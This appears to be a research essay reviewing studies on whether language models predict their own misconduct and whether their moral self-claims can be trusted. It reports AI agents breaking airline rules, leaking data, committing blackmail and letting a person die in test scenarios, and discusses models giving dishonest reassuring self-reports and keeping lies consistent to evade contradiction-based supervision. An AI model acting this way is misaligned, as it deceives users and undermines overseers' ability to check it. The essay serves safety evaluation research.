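Blandfort and Pawar used four agentic evaluations, two of which score the same conversations from τ²-bench. One measures whether the model breaks an airline's rules, and the other measures whether it hands the customer over to a human. The model has about 1,300 words of company rules, and the customer keeps demanding something the rules forbid. The software does not prevent the model from granting it.

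The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured rates for several methods. In the first three rows, the models saw the scenarios themselves.

| Method | PropensityBench | τ²-bench, policy | τ²-bench, transfer | Agentic misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers about itself | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Its answers about AI agents in general | 0.43 | −0.09 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
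| Other models' answers about themselves | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Model's behavior in similar scenarios | 0.11 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Cross-model behavior mean | 0.46 | −0.09 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The models' answers about themselves averaged 0.31 on the other five evaluations and 0.14 on these four. Scores for answers about AI agents in general fell by about as much, from 0.37 to 0.16, and the cross-model behavior mean fell from 0.69 to 0.26. Agentic behavior was harder to predict for every kind of predictor, so the low scores don't show a particular failure of self-knowledge.

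On PropensityBench and the airline tasks, the models also saw only how a run began and had to guess how the pressure would change or what the customer would do next. Missing information doesn't explain their errors on agentic misalignment, where they saw the full prompt, including every email. They still answered 0% almost every time, and their estimates were 33 points too low on average.

The researchers predicted agentic misalignment much better by observing a model in new scenarios than by asking it what it would do. For each condition, GPT-5.5 wrote 25 short scenarios from a general description. The model under test went through each scenario twice, and another model judged its behavior. The resulting rates correlated with the model's behavior in the original scenarios at 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.68).

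The result depended on capturing the right features of the situation. When GPT-5.5 also saw the original prompts, the correlation fell to 0.27. It copied the email inbox format but rarely the conflict that led to misconduct. In its imitations of the scenario where someone can die, the models nearly always behaved well, although some had let the person die in up to 85% of runs of the original. If an imitation can keep the format but leave out the conflict, a model's own imagined version might leave it out too.

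Watching was not a better method in general. Over the other eight evaluations, its average correlation was only about 0.11.

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-nano never misbehaved on agentic misalignment, so there was no difference between conditions to predict, and the figures in that column describe only the other seven entries. These three models' denials were correct as far as the test could show.

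### Do high stakes make a difference?

Agentic tasks differ from short prompts in length, complexity, and how much harm the model can do, so a low score on them can't show which difference is responsible. To find out whether high stakes reduce the self-advantage, researchers would have to vary only the stakes and compare M1's predictions with M2's. For example, M1 could handle otherwise identical refund requests for $5 and $50,000. Both models would train on M1's decisions about the small refunds, then predict its decisions about the large ones.

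The main studies of self-prediction contain no experiment like this. Agentic misalignment comes closest, because its 24 conditions vary the agent's goal and the threat it faces within a few scenarios. But Blandfort and Pawar report one correlation across all 24, which doesn't show whether predictions got worse as the threat grew. Chen and colleagues changed the stakes by telling GPT-4.1 that its decisions had real consequences, but they didn't ask any model for a prediction.

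High stakes don't always make misconduct more likely. In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents disclosed sensitive data in 41.5% of the scenarios where that was the risky action, but committed blackmail in only 0.3% of the blackmail scenarios. They suggest that safety training covers blackmail more clearly because it is so obviously illegal. If models are usually most careful where the possible harm is greatest, high-stakes misconduct may be hard to predict mostly because it is rare.

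### The case for a larger advantage

There is also reason to expect self-knowledge to help *more* on agentic tasks, because models often behave differently from one another on these tasks, which makes them harder for an outsider to predict. On τ²-bench policy, Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about 97% of the reliable variation in a model's behavior is specific to that model, the highest share in the study. Other models' behavior did not help predict a model's own (the correlation was −0.09), so a model with even slight access to its own tendencies could easily have made better predictions.

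The scores weakly support this. On both airline evaluations, models' answers about themselves were more accurate by 0.20 than their answers about AI agents in general. But other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior about as well as the model's own answers on one evaluation and better on the other, which they should not have done if the advantage came from self-knowledge. The comparison slightly favors the other models, because averaging their answers cancels some of their errors.

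There is too little data to settle this question. Each correlation on the airline evaluations is based on only seven tasks, so chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.4 in either direction. Averaging over eleven entries reduces this to 0.12 at best, and the actual figure is higher because all the models faced the same tasks. The 97% estimate of the model-specific share is uncertain for the same reason. On the tasks the researchers used to choose their settings, the cross-model behavior mean had a correlation of 0.32 with a model's behavior, which would imply a smaller model-specific share.

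The models in these agentic comparisons had also not been trained to predict their own behavior. A fairer test would train M1 and M2 on records of M1's airline conversations and use far more than seven tasks. It would take a lot of computation, since measuring M1's rate on a single task took eight conversations of up to 40 steps each.

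## What a self-advantage would and would not show about moral claims

Even if a larger test on agentic tasks found that M1 predicts its own conduct better than any available M2, a user who reads "I would not deceive you" would still have to decide how much to believe it. That depends partly on the kind of claim the model is making.

### Four kinds of claim

"I would refuse" is a forecast that researchers can check by giving the model the request. Self-prediction experiments therefore provide more direct evidence about it than about any other moral claim, provided they tested similar behavior. A self-advantage in predicting whether one reply will be a refusal would support "I would refuse this request", but would give little support to "I never help with fraud", which covers many requests in many wordings.

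"I care about honesty" is an ambiguous statement of value. It may mean that the model tends to tell the truth even when a lie would serve its purpose better. On this reading, it summarizes many predictions about behavior, and evidence that the model predicts itself well in such cases would support it. But it may mean only that the model ranks honesty highly when asked, which a questionnaire can confirm without showing how the model behaves. Or it may mean that the model has an attitude of caring, which the self-prediction experiments did not try to measure. Even on the first reading, the summary may be harder to get right than the separate predictions. Binder and colleagues note that models might be able to predict their behavior in concrete scenarios but unable to describe their general objectives by introspection.

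Suppose a model divides a bonus equally among four employees and says it did so because equal shares are fair. It could have predicted this choice perfectly and still be wrong about the reason, for example if it divides every sum equally regardless of the circumstances. To test the stated reason, researchers would have to change the case so that equal shares were plainly unfair, perhaps because one employee did all the work, then check whether the choice changed and whether the model had predicted the change. The experiments with hints and edited prompts work this way, and they found that models often leave out what influenced them. The model's statement can also serve as a justification rather than a causal explanation. In that case it requires no self-knowledge, since a reader can judge whether equal shares are fair without knowing anything about the model.

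"I can be harmed" is a claim about moral status. A being has moral status if it deserves moral consideration for its own sake, as most people think a dog does. An experimenter cannot check this claim by staging a situation and observing what the model does. Success at self-prediction could at most show that models can report some facts about themselves that they did not take from human writing. That would remove one reason for dismissing the claim, but it would not be evidence that the claim is true.

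### From self-advantage to trust

The argument that a self-advantage should make people trust a model's moral claims has several steps:

1. M1 predicts its own behavior better than the best fair outside predictor does.
2. M1 therefore has information about itself that outsiders lack.
3. M1 draws on information of this kind when it makes moral claims.
4. M1 honestly reports what the information indicates.
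5. M1's moral claims are therefore accurate enough to rely on.

Even if the first two steps are correct, M1's private information may be poor. A user needs accurate predictions, and M1 can predict itself better than another model does without being accurate. In Binder and colleagues' main comparison, Llama 70B predicted itself far better than GPT-4o predicted it, but was still wrong about itself more than half the time. Many of those questions had more than two possible answers, so the score does not carry over to a yes-or-no question about refusing.

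The third step requires success on easy checks to carry over to hard ones. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that models may have to extrapolate from easily verified examples, which are plentiful and well labeled, to examples where the ground truth is scarcer and noisier. They compare this to weak-to-strong generalization, which asks whether a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels can outperform that supervisor. The evidence so far is discouraging, because models that became much better at predicting single responses did not become better at predicting rates.

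The fourth step concerns honesty. A model might have accurate information that it would leak a file and still deny it, because its training rewarded reassuring answers or because admitting it would interfere with its task. It might also learn to report accurately only on the kinds of questions researchers check, which would be enough to score highly in every self-prediction experiment.

Better self-knowledge could make dishonesty harder to detect. Binder and colleagues warn that two copies of a model with different prompts could give consistent dishonest answers if each predicted the other's. This would weaken supervision that looks for contradictions among a model's answers.

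### How much "I would not" should change a user's mind

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company picks a model to handle its payments from 1,000 candidates, 100 of which would commit fraud given the opportunity. Before the company asks any questions, the risk that the model would commit fraud is 10%. The company then asks the model whether it would commit fraud, and the model answers, "I would not."

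Safe models give this answer 98% of the time, so 882 of the 900 safe models give it. If unsafe models give it 95% of the time, 95 of the 100 unsafe models give it too. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, gives the new risk:

risk after "I would not" = 95 / (95 + 882) ≈ 9.7%

The answer hardly changes the risk. If unsafe models gave that answer only 30% of the time, the risk would fall to 30 / (30 + 882), or about 3.3%.

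| | Unsafe models say "I would not" 95% of the time | Unsafe models say it 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Risk before asking | 10% | 10% |
| Risk after "I would not" | 9.7% | 3.3% |
| Risk after any other answer | 21.7% | 79.5% |

The last row shows that an admission or an evasion can be much more informative than a denial. Even in the first case, a model whose response isn't "I would not" is more than twice as risky as one picked at random.

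This calculation does not include a self-advantage. A self-advantage could matter only by lowering the 95%, because an unsafe model that knows what it would do can admit it, though it must also be disposed to do so. Llama's reply that it would give in to users 0% of the time, whatever the exam subject, is an example of an answer that a model gives regardless of the facts.

Estimating the two percentages would be difficult because researchers would need a group of models they already knew to be unsafe. They could train some models to misbehave, but those might be more or less likely to report it than models that had become unsafe by accident.

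The company would usually also have other evidence, such as safety test results, which may overlap with the evidence from the model's own answer. Suppose every unsafe model that can pass the tests also says "I would not". Once a model has passed, that answer provides no further reassurance, even if unsafe models as a whole give it only 30% of the time. Asking the same model ten times doesn't help much either, because all ten answers may be wrong for the same reason.

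### Reliable claims without privileged access

A model's claims about itself can earn trust without privileged access, as a meteorologist's forecasts do, if people can compare earlier claims with what happened. Suppose a developer measured how often a model gets invoice dates wrong and put the figure in its instructions. The model could then truthfully tell users, "I get about one date in 50 wrong," and anyone else who had read the instructions could tell them the same thing.

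Blandfort and Pawar similarly point out that a system able to look up records of its own behavior could make accurate first-person statements without any introspective mechanism. In their experiments, such a record helped, although an outside analyst made better use of it.

A track record also lets users quantify their trust. Suppose a model predicts "I would not" for 300 different tasks, researchers run all 300, and every prediction proves correct. If future tasks are like these, the researchers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. But the record may be a poor guide to unusual tasks or to a later version of the model. Privileged access would be most valuable in those cases, if it worked there.

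### Do stated values predict conduct?

Several studies have compared what models say they prefer or value with what they do. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five frontier models. Each model's preferences among a set of entities were consistent across two methods of measurement. When a simulated user asked for advice about donations, all five models gave advice that matched these preferences without being told to. They also refused more often to recommend donations to entities they preferred less.

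On a set of yes-or-no questions, two models were slightly more accurate when the task involved an entity they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant relationship. Slama and colleagues found no evidence that preferences affected performance on complex agentic tasks. But *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when an agentic task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. So preferences may influence some aspects of agentic work and not others.

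The relation between a model's stated preferences and its advice may be weak evidence about its self-knowledge. Asking a model which charity it prefers is similar to asking which charity it recommends, so agreement between the answers is not very surprising. Choices of this kind can be consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that rankings inferred from some of seven models' choices predicted their other choices between similar outcomes with 94.4% accuracy on average. It also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behavior.

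Blandfort and Pawar list Slama and colleagues' work among the studies that lack an outside prediction. If most models prefer the same charities, another model's preferences might have predicted the advice just as well.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* directly tested a moral trait, altruism, in 24 models. Each model filled in a 15-item questionnaire about its own altruism and then made choices in 17 scenarios, such as whether to keep $100 or donate it. The correlation between self-reported and measured altruism was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66, which is consistent with either a useful relationship or none. The gap between self-reports and choices varied widely across models. Grok 4 Fast rated itself 89% altruistic and chose altruistically 56% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated itself 81% and did so 85% of the time.

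The study had no outside predictor, but its published averages allow a rough comparison with one. Guessing the average rate of 65.6% for every model, without using the questionnaires, would typically have been off by about 9 points, while taking each model's claim at face value would typically have been off by about 16. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a questionnaire score is not a forecast of a percentage. The scenarios were also framed as advice to a friend, so the models were recommending altruism to someone else instead of giving anything up themselves.

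Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, suspected that earlier studies had found weak relationships because their questions were too general. They drew on the Theory of Planned Behavior, a psychological theory in which a person's attitudes and intentions toward a specific action predict that action. For example, they asked a model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it was cautious in general. They tested 11 models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. The honesty task measured only how reliably a model adjusts its stated confidence.

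Each model answered the questions and did the tasks under 54 combinations of settings, to test whether its behavior varied with its answers. When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, the average correlation between answers and behavior for the first three tasks was 0.40, about as high as in studies of people. Answers about broad personality traits barely predicted behavior.

The researchers then put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, which is closer to how a user would rely on a model's statement.

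| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the relationship disappeared. The models still described themselves similarly, but they behaved differently when the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that answering the questions had influenced the behavior. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation overall.

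The implicit bias results are the most worrying for anyone who takes moral claims at face value. Models gave more stereotyped responses in the settings where they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. The researchers had expected this, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern.

The study's main analysis had no outside predictor. It also compared each model only with itself under different settings, so it doesn't show whether a model's answers distinguish its conduct from that of other models.

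The match between stated values and conduct also depends on how researchers ask about values. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between two at a time. They compared these rankings with the values the models favored in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model had to choose one value from each pair, and about 0.7 when it could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" and the researchers counted only its definite answers. A model's value statements may therefore be more informative when it can decline to state a preference. But when the researchers allowed the same answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models, because few definite choices were left to compare. This study also had no outside predictor.

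### The hopeful case

In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) hold that current models' statements about their inner states are worthless as evidence. A model may produce the sentence "I am in pain" because people write such sentences, or a denial of consciousness because human raters rewarded such denials. But self-reports are a main source of evidence about what people feel, and Perez and Long think training might make them informative for AI systems too.

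They propose to train a model on many questions about itself with known answers, such as how accurate it is on a topic, which tools it can use or which part of a prompt most influenced its answer. They would hold back whole categories of question for testing. A model that applied concepts like "uncertainty" to itself correctly might learn to apply new ones, such as "internal representation". If it succeeded with these, it might also apply "desire" and "pain" to itself correctly, although nobody could check those answers directly.

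Their plan includes a second model as a control. The first model would learn to answer both factual questions and questions about itself, while the second would learn to answer only factual questions, some of them on similar topics. If the first model then said 60% of the time that it had desires, and the second said so 40% of the time, the ratio of 1.5 would suggest that the training in self-knowledge had shifted the answer toward yes. This is better than asking one model alone, but it can't establish that the shift was toward the truth, because the training might only have made the model more inclined to talk about itself as a person would.

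Perez and Long also recommend checking whether a model gives the same answer when the wording changes. If it says no to "Can you feel pain?" and yes to "Are you able to feel pain?", neither answer is much evidence. But contradictions would not show that the model lacks feelings. Perez and Long give the example of a parrot that says both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain" and plausibly can feel it. Consistent answers are also weak evidence if an introspective model could keep its lies consistent in the way Binder and colleagues describe.

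They add that a system pursuing a goal might claim to be suffering because the claim makes people help it. The training might also create the state it is meant to detect, since some theories hold that consciousness consists partly in representing one's own internal states. For these and other reasons, they are not confident that self-reports can become reliable enough to be useful.

Perez and Long also co-wrote *Looking Inward*, and Binder and colleagues think their results make this program more plausible. Simple finetuning produced a self-advantage, so more capable models and better training might achieve much more. They hope that a model could one day report dangerous goals or unstated assumptions before its release. They argue that a model already uses its internal states in sophisticated ways, so it probably has representations that help interpret those states, while a human or a second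 model would have to learn such representations from scratch.

This is a reason to continue the research. But Perez and Long would gain confidence in a model's answers about pain only if its training carried over to quite different questions about the model that researchers can check, which has not yet been shown. Binder and colleagues' training barely carried over to other tests of self-knowledge.

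### The sceptical case

Blandfort and Pawar take the opposite view of the statements that models make now. In their account, a model's description of its own conduct is mostly a theory of how AI assistants behave in general, biased in the model's favor. They therefore recommend treating a model's statements about itself, such as "I would not", as generic forecasts that need checking rather than as reassurance.

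The researchers suggest that the forecasts are generic because models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from their training text, and the usual training does not reward them for tracking their own tendencies. This would explain why different models describe themselves similarly, but the researchers did not test the explanation by changing the training text.

They advise measuring the behavior where possible. Where it isn't, they suggest using measurements of a similar model or asking what capable AI agents in general would do, preferably with the exact situation in the question. In their data, answers to the generic question were at least as accurate, and less biased.

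Blandfort and Pawar have the stronger evidence on forecasts of harmful behavior by today's models, because they measured that behavior, while the hopeful case relies on future training. Their results are much weaker evidence about the other kinds of claim. They did not test whether models give the true reasons for their choices, and a correlation between predicted and measured rates is not evidence about whether a model can suffer.

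### How people predict their own generosity

People have privileged access to many of their own thoughts and feelings, but they can still predict their own moral conduct poorly. In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked university students about an upcoming charity sale of daffodils. The students expected only 56% of their peers to buy at least one flower, but 83% predicted that they would buy one themselves. After the sale, 43% said they had.

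The students therefore overestimated their own generosity by 40 points and their peers' by 13. Epley and Dunning found that people use base rates (how common a behavior is in the population) to predict what others will do, but are reluctant to apply them to themselves.

The students clearly resemble models that give less flattering answers about AI agents in general than about themselves, but the causes may differ. A student who expects to buy a daffodil may be relying on real good intentions and forgetting how often people fail to act on them, while a model may have no comparable information to rely on. The averages also don't show whether students who predicted a purchase were more likely to make one than students who didn't predict one.

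People's privileged access to their own intentions does not guarantee that they will predict their own conduct accurately, even when there is no reason to suspect a lie. This is a reason for caution about inferring from a model's self-advantage that it can be trusted.

### Predicting and committing

The philosopher Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people usually don't answer questions about their own future conduct by predicting it. Someone who asks herself "Will I tell him the truth?" can take what Moran calls the theoretical stance and look for evidence, such as how often she has been honest with him before. She can also take the deliberative stance, in which she considers whether she *ought* to tell him and makes up her mind. Her answer then expresses a commitment, and it has authority because the decision is hers, not because she has better evidence about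 herself.

Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop and then finds himself near a gaming table. If he treats his resolution as a psychological fact and uses it to predict his behavior, he will notice that such resolutions often fail, and it will not keep him from gambling. The resolution can hold him back only if he remains committed to it. Someone who told a friend "I will not gamble" only because the statistics favored it would be making a prediction when the friend wanted a promise.

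If a model's "I will not deceive you" is a commitment, self-prediction experiments test the wrong thing. Another model, M2, might predict M1's conduct better than M1 does, just as a friend might predict a gambler's conduct better than the gambler does, but M1 could still be the only one able to commit itself. If M1 made a commitment and later lies, it has broken its word rather than just made a wrong forecast about itself. That difference may affect how people judge the model, but the user has been lied to either way.

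Whether a model can make a commitment depends partly on whether saying "I will not" affects what it does next. It might within one conversation, because the words stay in the text that the model processes, and Kocielnik and colleagues' results for sycophancy suggest that earlier answers can influence later behavior. But the same results count against a lasting commitment. The statement does not change the model's weights, and a new conversation does not include it unless someone adds it.

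A reminder may not be enough. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and the Claude models' choices consistently moved further away. A ranking of 16 values is a much vaguer guide than a promise not to do one particular thing, so a reminder of such a promise might work better.

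Across conversations, "I will not" could still express a stable policy that training has built into the weights. But the model would not be making a decision by saying it, and researchers would have to check the record of the model's behavior to find out whether the policy exists.

A commitment in Moran's sense also requires the model to settle the question by considering reasons and to stand by the answer because of them. Behavior alone may not show whether the model does this. Researchers could still test whether saying "I will not" affects M1's conduct, by having M1 say it before a random half of its tasks and comparing the two halves. If M1 misbehaved less after saying it, that would be a reason to ask for the statement, even if M1 predicted its own behavior no better than M2 did.
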